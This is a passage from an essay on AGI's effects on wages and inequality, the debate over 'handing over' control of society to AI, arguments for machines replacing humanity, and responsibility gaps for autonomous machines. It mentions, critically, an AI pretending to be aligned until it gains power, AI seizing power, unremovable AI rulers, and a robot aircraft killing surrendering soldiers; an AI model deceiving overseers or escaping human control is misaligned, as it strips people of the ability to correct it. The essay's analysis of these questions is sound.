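where *H* is the computing power it would take to replace everybody. The labour share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). *H* stays the same while *Q* grows, so the share tends to zero, although wages do not.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion brains perform at most 10<sup>28</sup>, so labour would then receive a vanishingly small share of income. That is a long way off, however, because he puts the present capacity of the world's computers at 10<sup>21</sup>. This equals only 1,000 to 100,000 brains and would have to double at least 16 times to match everyone alive. The comparison is crude, since a program may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job. Still, it suggests that machines could be better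 than people at everything and yet remain scarce for years, and Smith would be right during that time.

Restrepo argues that comparative advantage will not keep machines out of any essential work forever. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy and policing. If only people did this work, their fixed numbers would limit growth, so machines must eventually do some of it. Other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. People might keep hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics for good. But pay for these jobs would be limited too, because people will keep them only while they do them more cheaply than machines.

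Restrepo also proves that wages as a whole end up higher than they were before AGI. Otherwise, he argues, workers could set up a zone without AGI and carry on as before. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's results because Restrepo compares the AGI world with an economy that runs on human skill alone. In Korinek and Suh's table, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. Workers lose what they gained in between, when machines were plentiful but production still needed people. Restrepo admits that his proof weakens if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for them.

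His result is also about total wages, so one worker can lose badly while others gain. If computing is plentiful when programmers work out how to automate the last task in a worker's trade, her pay drops immediately to the ceiling.

### Work that people might keep

The ceiling does not apply if customers insist on a person. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss the "relational sector", where part of what the customer wants is the human being. For example, people still watch humans play chess, although computers play far better.

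Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as people think. He asks whether you would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Presumably you would not, but his argument is much weaker for weddings or funerals than for medicine.

If the preference lasts, workers could do well with a small share of a large economy. Suppose the labour share is 60% today. If output rose tenfold and people spent a tenth of it on services from other people, the labour share would fall to 10%, but total pay would be two-thirds higher than now. This requires people to keep wanting one another's company and services even when they have plenty of money. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car, and there may not be enough such jobs for everyone who wants one.

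Governments could also reserve some jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and show that enough of them would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But a reserved job may be hard to defend once machines do it better. A defendant who knew that AI judges were fairer would have a good reason to ask for one. Governments could instead slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, slowing it from about year 14 keeps wages growing, but the country eventually gives up almost everything it could have produced.

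### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett, who doubted that losing relative power would be so bad for people, is gloomier about their pay. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below what a person needs to stay alive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He uses a standard formula for output:

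*Y* = *A* *L*<sup>*a*</sup> *K*<sup>*b*</sup> *W*<sup>*c*</sup>

*W* is land, and the exponents add up to 1. An AGI can do any job a person can, so building more AGIs has the same effect as adding workers.

With *a* at 0.6, *b* at 0.35 and *c* at 0.05, wages fall by 94% if AGIs make the workforce a thousand times larger while the number of factories and roads stays the same. Barnett thinks something like this could happen in the short run, because computers are much easier to multiply than railways. But AGIs would build factories too. If capital also grows a thousandfold, only land stays scarce, and wages fall by just 29%, which better technology could easily make up.

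Barnett argues that, in the long run, technology cannot keep making up for scarce land, because progress has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is surely impossible, but on this argument wages might not fall for thousands of years. They could fall much sooner if machines covered farmland with solar panels, because land would then take a larger share of income than the formula's fixed exponents allow.

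Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AGIs would not starve when human wages fell, so wages could keep falling until they reached the cost of running an AGI. Comparative advantage means that people could still find work, but it would not stop wages from falling, so the work might not pay enough to buy food.

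Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off, because wages are only one kind of income. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the matter. Their conclusion depends on who receives the other kinds of income, which the models leave out. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, a single representative household owns all the capital and does all the work, so it recovers any lost wages as returns on its machines.

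### Who would own the machines?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that the French economist Thomas Piketty will be right about the future of inequality. He argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without end, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered its returns and raised wages, because tools such as hammers are worth less when there are too few workers to use them. They expect this to change because robots don't need workers to operate them.

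The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a coefficient of 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

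In fact, the mix of assets people own is very uneven. Poorer Americans who own anything mostly own part of a house, which is no use for building robots. The Gini coefficient for share ownership is above 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have been catching up by giving new equipment to underused workers, but that strategy fails once equipment can run without workers.

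In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but not that the share will reach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital to keep growing faster than labour for ever. Albrecht points out that machines wear out and become obsolete, so a bigger stock of capital loses more each year. Fast progress in AI increases these losses, because next year's chips make this year's less valuable. If returns fall below what savers demand, capital stops growing, and its share might settle at 60% or 70%.

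Albrecht is right about the endpoint, but inequality could become extreme well before then. If 70% of income went to capital and ownership stayed as it is, most Americans would live on their share of the remaining 30%. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that people who make economic arguments about AI tend to assume their opponents misunderstand basic economics. Albrecht mostly avoids this and says which assumption would have to fail.

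### Taxes, public funds and basic income

Trammell and Patel think that a steep worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to contain inequality. Albrecht objects that such a tax would reduce investment, leaving workers with fewer machines to work with and lower wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, he is right as long as labour is scarce. Once machines can do everything, the wage is *A* however much capital there is, so the tax no longer lowers it. The same tax might therefore lower wages in 2030 but not in 2060, and legislators will probably not know whether labour is still scarce.

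The tax would also be hard to collect. Suppose a country raises its rate, and investors respond by putting all their new money in a country with a lower one. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital after about a decade. At 100% a year, which they think possible with full automation, it would take one year. Land cannot move, but the owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them would not raise enough to prevent extreme inequality. A flat tax on spending, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would discourage saving less, but it would leave a few people owning the capital. Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, partly because people seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves.

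Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Norway does something similar with its oil money, but it owned much of the oil. A government that wanted to own part of the AI industry would have to buy or take shares in AI companies, and buying them gets harder as their price rises.

A tax or a fund could pay for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of what the country produces. That is a large share today, but in an economy ten times larger the same payments would take only about 1% of output.

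In a large American trial, which Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that those who received the larger sum were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower than the other group's. They did not find the better jobs that some supporters had hoped for.

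The trial offers some reassurance that free money would not make everyone stop working, though the recipients knew the payments would end. Working a little less would also hardly matter in an economy that did not need the work. The trial cannot show how people would live with no jobs to go back to, because its recipients could always look for one.

### The record so far

None of this is visible yet in the headline figures. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million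 people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest.

The layoff count could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because companies with falling sales prefer to tell shareholders that they are replacing people with AI, or too low because companies that stop hiring junior staff lay nobody off. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) looked for this second effect in American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and found practically no effect on pay or hours. Both findings can be true, since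 young people looking for a first job are a small part of the workforce. Both studies predate the AI systems of 2026.

Existing data can't yet show which model is right, because the models' predictions for the early years are mostly the same. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages grow at first, much as they do in the scenario where wages never collapse. The number of horses in America was likewise still growing in 1900, before it fell. Companies have also barely begun to use AI. Fortune cites Census Bureau figures showing that only a quarter of American businesses use it at all.

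Unemployment is also the wrong thing to look at, because in both Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's, everyone who wants a job has one while the wage or the labour share collapses. A country could have 4% unemployment while its workers' pay fell by half. It would be more useful to track the pay of people in trades where AI can already do every task, the cost of renting enough computing to replace them, and the number of workers it takes to build more machines. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to tell whether capital is starting to reproduce itself without people. The extra construction workers at the data centres suggest that building more machines still takes a lot of people.

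## Should people hand control over to machines that decide better?

People could also deliberately give AI systems lasting authority over society's direction, usually because they expect the systems to use it better than people do. This is called a handover. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had argued with Steven Pinker about the dangers of AI, defended the idea in an essay called "Against Against Handover". He thinks AI could kill everyone, but also that if people managed to build one they could trust, they might do well to put it in charge.

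*AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) summarises Alexander's distinction between handover and succession, in which machines replace humanity. People who favour a handover still put human interests first, and think aligned AI systems might serve those interests best if they were in control. People who favour succession want AI to inherit the Earth even at humanity's expense. Alexander finds the first view plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety rejects the second.

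### From finishing a task to governing

Hardly anyone objects to all delegation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says he gives an AI some decision-making power whenever he leaves it to write code for him. Legislatures have begun to do the same. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, reports that the French government built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments, and that a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States reported using AI. A staffer who asks a model to summarise 400 amendments is letting it decide which ones her boss will notice, though he can still read the rest if he has time.

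Alexander's essay goes much further and describes five kinds of handover, which Parekh lists in order as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name alludes to Turkey's army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. For decades it let politicians govern but removed governments it thought had betrayed the republic. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave people in office and step in only in a crisis. A President Claude would hold a job that a person holds now, and a Parliament of Angels suggests many benevolent systems that have to agree with one another. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

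Alexander seems to like the last version best. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, they might as well ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

How much an AI decides matters less than whether people can dismiss it. An AI serving a four-year term as president might run nearly everything and still lose the next election. But nobody could ever get rid of an AI night watchman whose job included stopping anyone from building a rival, even if it hardly ever acted.

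### The case for handing over

Supporters of handover usually treat government as a service. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of authority along these lines in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, someone has authority over you if following their instructions would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than relying on your own judgement would. A captain who lets a harbour pilot steer loses nothing he should want to keep. If a machine could steer through the harbour better than any pilot, Raz's test would seem to favour the machine.

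Refusing better decisions can also lead to deaths. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If self-driving cars would halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 avoidable deaths, and a legislator who banned them to keep humans at the wheel would need a very good reason. According to *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others apply this reasoning to AI more widely. They think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone.

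Supporters also point out that most people in most centuries accepted slavery or something close to it, and they see no particular reason to think people today have stopped making moral mistakes of that size. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought argues for handing control to AI systems that reflect philosophically, because they would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral atrocity without noticing. The author responds to the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the present course may disenfranchise far more beings, because digital minds would have no political rights. On this view, one way to hand over control is to give AI systems those rights.

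That reply depends on digital minds having interests of their own, which nobody has established. It also implies a bigger change than it seems to, because if each copy of a model had a vote, people would fairly soon be a minority of voters.

The most practical argument for handing over control is that a machine that served everyone could look safer than the people who would otherwise rule. In *AI 2040*, a proposal published by the AI Futures Project, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues expect that if AI companies keep racing and somehow succeed at alignment, a tiny group of people, possibly one person, would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

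The weakest part of the case is the step from driving to governing. People agree on what a driver should do, and road deaths are easy to count, but voters disagree about what a government should do. A machine might predict exactly how a higher pension age would affect the budget and bricklayers' knees, but that would not tell it how to weigh one against the other. Raz exempts from his test matters in which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Most people, for example, would let a machine choose their antibiotics but not their husband, even if it had an excellent record of choosing both.

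### What makes the machine boss?

The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by the wise by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some people know better than others how to govern. But he thinks political authority has to be justifiable on grounds that no reasonable point of view among the people under it would reject, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

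Machines could come to be recognized as better than people at forecasting or engineering, as they already are at chess. It is much harder to see what record would convince both a Catholic and a libertarian that a machine had the right view of abortion. John Danaher warned in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that if people cannot follow how an algorithm reaches its decisions, they cannot take part in them or object to them properly, however good the results are. A language model can offer explanations, but an explanation simple enough for voters may leave out the reasons that mattered.

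John Stuart Mill raised two objections to rule by a perfect despot in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). The first was that such a ruler would have to be all-seeing as well as good, which practically ruled out any human. A superintelligence would come much closer. His second objection has lasted better. He expected people to become passive if their government did all their deciding for them, since few people bother to form views that will never affect anything. Supporters of handover can answer that people would still have families, friends and sports clubs to run. Parekh notes that several founders of AI companies keep returning to a similar picture in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds run a rich civilisation and people live well in their care. Mill would presumably have liked the novels' humans but thought they had too little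 to do. Neither he nor Banks had any evidence about such a society, because there has never been one.

A further objection applies even if everybody flourishes. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave could not stop him. A benevolent AI that nobody can remove has the same power over everyone. You could reply that an AI whose character really was fixed would be more like a constitution than a master. But nobody could correct such an AI's mistakes, whereas constitutions can usually be amended.

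Another objection concerns consent. Teslo, a scientist and writer, asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into any of this. Zhou (2026) writes in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, "I do not consent". A machine that ruled the whole planet might not let people vote against it or leave. People can do either with the governments they were born under, even though they never consented to those governments.

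Zhou questions alignment itself. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills competing for control, so there is no single human will for a machine to serve. He also thinks any permanent peace will have permanent losers, who are right to reject it. This is a strong objection to Alexander's God, which would have to pick winners, but a weaker one to a night watchman that only stopped people from killing one another. Some permanent defeats are also welcome, such as the one the Thirteenth Amendment to the American constitution was meant to impose on slaveholders.

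### Whether to wait

Before handing control to Alexander's God, people must determine, to their own satisfaction, that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone ever could. Even years of good behavior would be weak evidence, since a misaligned AI might be pretending until it had power.

People can gain a lot by checking an AI for longer before a handover that cannot be undone. Suppose the handover would double the value of every later year if the AI were benevolent and make every later year worthless if it were not, and that the chance of benevolence is now 90%. Handing over today gives an expected value of 1.8 a year, compared with 1 for carrying on as before. If ten years of testing and repair would raise the chance to 99%, the expected value after a handover would rise to 1.98 a year. People who waited would miss ten years of benefits, but after about 55 years their expected total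 would be higher and would remain so.

These figures are invented, and they leave out the risk of some other irreversible disaster during the wait, such as a less careful developer's AI seizing power. That risk heavily affects the result. If it were 1% a year, people would have about a 90% chance of getting through the ten years, and the expected value of waiting would be 1.79, slightly worse than handing over at once. Someone who thinks the world can wait safely should therefore want to wait a long time, while someone who thinks it can't might hand over to a machine they don't entirely trust. One of the builders told Teslo much the same thing. He said handover was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and it was better than everyone dying.

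Mowshowitz does not want people to hand control to AI, but as far as he can tell, every alternative that people have suggested either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders take an approach he calls "The Plan is No Plan": they know that handover is a bad answer, have no better one, and speak vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will work it out later.

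The instability comes from competition. Mowshowitz quotes a post by an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, but that siding with machines has been the best predictor of success for any organisation in recent decades. He adds that organisations end up giving more of themselves to the machines, whatever their original goals. Vernor Vinge made a similar argument in 1993 against building strict rules into machines.

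Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, has proposed an alternative in which AI systems monitor other AI systems, and the aligned ones are kept far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but replies that the scheme needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

*AI 2040* describes how the world might safely delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to build it. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so no one gets far ahead in secret. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably meaning that each could destroy the other's computers if the other cheated. Larsen, Dean and colleagues recommend this plan but do not expect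 it to happen. Teslo treats it as the most concrete account anyone has written of handing control to machines, so the plan may only postpone that choice.

Mowshowitz is right that critics should offer an alternative, and most of those who object on principle have not. But he does not show that handing over control would be stable, and failing to find a better plan in a few years does not prove that none exists. In the 1780s, respected political writers held that a republic could survive only in a small territory. Most of history supported them, but the United States has since survived as a large republic.

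Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks the sense of inevitability is itself the problem. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard on October 22, 2026, he describes a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He wrote the essay in his own name and states that the views are not necessarily OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people hold this belief because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. Ball despises this consensus and would rather people used AI to expand their own abilities, much as Vinge recommended in 1993.

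Ball's evidence is that people who hold this view have been wrong about the pace. He argues that if they had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence about what comes later, because in Korinek and Suh's model of automation, wages rise before they collapse. Ball admits he could be wrong. He thinks liberalism may have to give up many of its "foundational tenets" if companies run entirely by AI start to beat those run by people.

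### The quarrel of November 2026

The argument reached a wider public in the second half of November. On November 16, a few days before Anthropic went public, the investor Bill Gurley urged everyone who thinks about AI to learn the word "handoverism". On November 25, Madison Mills of the news site Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI.

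The central claim rests on unnamed sources. People familiar with internal discussions told Mills of a "consensus" among some employees that people will eventually hand authority to superintelligent systems safely, and that in many cases they should. The report does not say how many employees hold this view, so "consensus" may mean only that those who hold it agree with each other. Mowshowitz suspects that "top AI executives" largely stands for a position that OpenAI often promotes.

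The rivals who spoke publicly did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a *New York Times* conference the same month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

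Mills also collected things that Amodei had said on the record. They vary a good deal in how close they come to handover:

- In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. This is the self-driving car again.
- The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
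- In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to the humans in them.
- In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values.

The last of these is the closest to government, because elections are largely about who gets what. Amodei presented it as a possibility but did not recommend it. He has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than machines.

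A slide that came out in a lawsuit summed up the future that Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills calls it a product vision slide from several years ago. Mowshowitz places it in a 2023 presentation about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. It's hard to know what the slide's writer meant, since a god confined to a box could not rule unless it persuaded someone to let it out. The slide shows little more than that somebody at Anthropic in 2023 was willing to put the idea in a presentation, perhaps as a joke.

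Amodei answered the same day. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He too called giving government to AI "a terrible idea", and he compared it with the old case for autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". This is close to Estlund's position.

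He then distinguished governing from automating a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program from start to finish. He described his view on automating tasks as mixed. He said automation is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives, but he would consider slowing or stopping some uses to protect jobs, or to keep AI from building more powerful AI without enough supervision. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

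Amodei's distinction is clear for a car and for a parliament, but much less clear for cases in between. Drafting a budget, ruling on a disability claim and planning an air campaign are all tasks, and a government consists largely of such tasks. If AI did all of them from start to finish, people could end up as powerless as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even though nobody had handed over government on any particular day. The distinction would be more useful with a test, such as whether some person can still reverse the decision and understands it well enough to know when to do so.

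People who closely study Anthropic disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports handover. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the industry's plans, says the denial matches all the public statements by Amodei that he knows of. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also disavowed the silent consensus. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at the company have been much more explicit. According to Parekh, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff", but that doesn't mean he wants one. Ball expects many people in the industry to agree that handover is coming, but he told Mills that they "don't always think it's good".

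Nobody knows how common this view is. Teslo estimated that 30% to 40% of AI safety people outside the AI companies hold it in some form, and that it is more common among those with core jobs inside the companies. She based the figure on her impression from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco. In Parekh's account, the figure seems to include people who are merely resigned to handover, but Williams later described it as the share who support handover.

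Altman and Amodei described the same idea with the same two words within a month of each other. Both of their companies sell agents that take over longer and longer tasks. Judging by their public statements, Castro is probably right that the two sides differ less than the rhetoric suggests.

### Should machines replace people altogether?

A handover is supposed to benefit people, but a few thinkers have argued that the machines' own future matters more. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an affectionate version of this view in *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, descended from its culture instead of its genes. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while, after which the machines would go off to seek their fortunes while their aged parents "silently fade away". Even if the machines were like our children, most people would object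 to being displaced by them while still alive.

Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989) that the main political question of the 21st century would be who or what should be the dominant species on the planet. He called for a world conference on the subject, and later predicted a war over it that would kill billions.

The best-known living defender of succession is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training machines by reward. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single body speaks for humanity and decides how the world should run, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power over time. He concluded that succession, to machines or to people enhanced by them, is more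 or less inevitable, and that people can choose whether to be proud of their successors or horrified by them.

The last step is the one Alan Turing borrowed from Samuel Butler, and it needs the same support here as it did then. The first step is true, but it proves less than Sutton needs, because countries can cooperate without a world government. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did. Even if all four steps were right, they would only show that succession will happen, and inevitable things, such as death, can still be bad.

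Elon Musk now appears to hold something like Sutton's attitude. Teslo recalls that he first took an interest in AI to fight the successionism of Larry Page, a founder of Google. Musk used to say he hoped humanity was not just the biological bootloader (the small program that starts a computer and loads the main system) for digital superintelligence. But in 2026 he said that if superintelligence reached the stars, this would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Teslo also quotes the essayist Ginevra Davis as saying that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She has overheard people say that it would be fine for everyone to disappear if something better replaced them, though she does not think many believe it.

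These are mostly attitudes. The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a proper argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), which runs roughly like this:

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. Those future generations need not be human. What matters is how well their lives go.
3. People may soon be able to make artificial creatures with whatever minds they choose, including ones whose lives go much better than human lives.
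4. The planet's resources can support more of these creatures if they do not have to support humans as well.
5. So people should arrange for humanity to end and leave the planet to them.

The argument does not require killing anyone, since one generation could have no children. It is also harder to dismiss than it looks, because most people accept its first premise when discussing climate change, and anyone who rejects the second has to explain why being human matters in itself when being white or male does not.

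One reply is that the creatures might feel nothing. A machine could talk about its happiness, as language models already can, without having any. Nick Bostrom compared a future full of brilliant, unconscious machines to "a Disneyland without children". By Shiller's own standard, that future would be worthless. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell it apart from one in which the machines are conscious, so replacing humanity would be rash even if every premise of Shiller's argument were true.

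Another reply is that we owe the happy artificial beings nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that making people happy is good but creating happy people is morally neutral. Nobody would miss out if the artificial beings were never created, whereas replacing humans with them would deprive people alive now of the grandchildren they hoped for. But the same reasoning seems to permit using up the planet as long as nobody is born afterwards, which strikes most people as wrong.

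In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published in 2006, Bernard Williams responded to the comparison between favouring humans and racism. He imagined benevolent and very capable aliens who come to Earth and fairly conclude that the universe would be better without humans. He thought the right response to a human who agreed with them was to ask, "Which side are you on?" Williams argued that a white person who favours white people is choosing among humans, so the others can demand a justification in terms they all share. He saw no neutral position outside humanity from which people owe the universe a defence of their own existence. Many philosophers think this dismisses the comparison too quickly, because the aliens can also suffer and reason, and could presumably demand a justification too.

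The premise about resources may be the weakest. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Artificial minds do not need air or mild weather, so they could use practically everything beyond the Earth and leave people here. Shiller could reply that the last billionth would still support a great many lives better than ours. But then he would be asking humanity to die out for a gain of less than one part in a billion, and the loss to people would no longer be small compared with the gain.

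## Who is responsible when a machine does harm that no one chose?

Most of the harm that machines do will be far less severe than human extinction. A program may misread a scan or steer a car into a cyclist even though nobody who built, sold or used it wanted that, and the victims will still want someone to be held responsible.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person, and both go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over what they did, and must have known what they were doing. We don't blame a driver who has his first epileptic seizure at the wheel, because he has no control over the car. Nor do we blame a nurse who unknowingly injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled it. But ignorance is an excuse only if it isn't your own fault, so we would blame a nurse who injected the wrong drug without reading the label.

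A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should answer, though no person meets these conditions.

### Lifts and robot aircraft

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary machines. The maker specifies what the machine will do, and anyone who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the result. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

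Nobody can write such a specification for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that constantly adjust to the traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since delivery and that it could not have predicted the result. The delay may not even be a defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

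Matthias thinks programmers have lost control by degrees. A programmer who writes every line can find a mistake and correct it. One who trains a neural network can only test it, because there is no list inside it of what it has learned. If the network goes on learning at work, the tests go out of date. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. (Arthur Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are always its maker's fits only the programmer who writes every line.)

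Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It knows they want to surrender and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmer.** She may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. In any case, a machine that really makes its own choices will make some she could not predict. Blaming her would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
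- **The commander.** An officer who fires artillery answers for shells that go astray. But if the aircraft picks its own targets, he would be punished for a decision he did not control.
- **The machine.** Holding it responsible means being able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to pity.

Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He therefore concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

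Sparrow compares robot aircraft to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be held responsible for them. The comparison suggests a way to assign blame. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. Prosecutors did not have to show that he controlled what each child did, because putting children into battle was itself a crime. Similarly, if Sparrow is right that using robot aircraft is wrong, an officer who knows this and uses them anyway is to blame at least for using them.

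### Approving without judging

One remedy is to have a person approve every important decision. Sparrow doubts this will last, because air combat may soon require decisions faster than a person can make them. Even a pilot with the final say may depend on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. Matthias argues that people cannot properly supervise a machine that has better information than they do.

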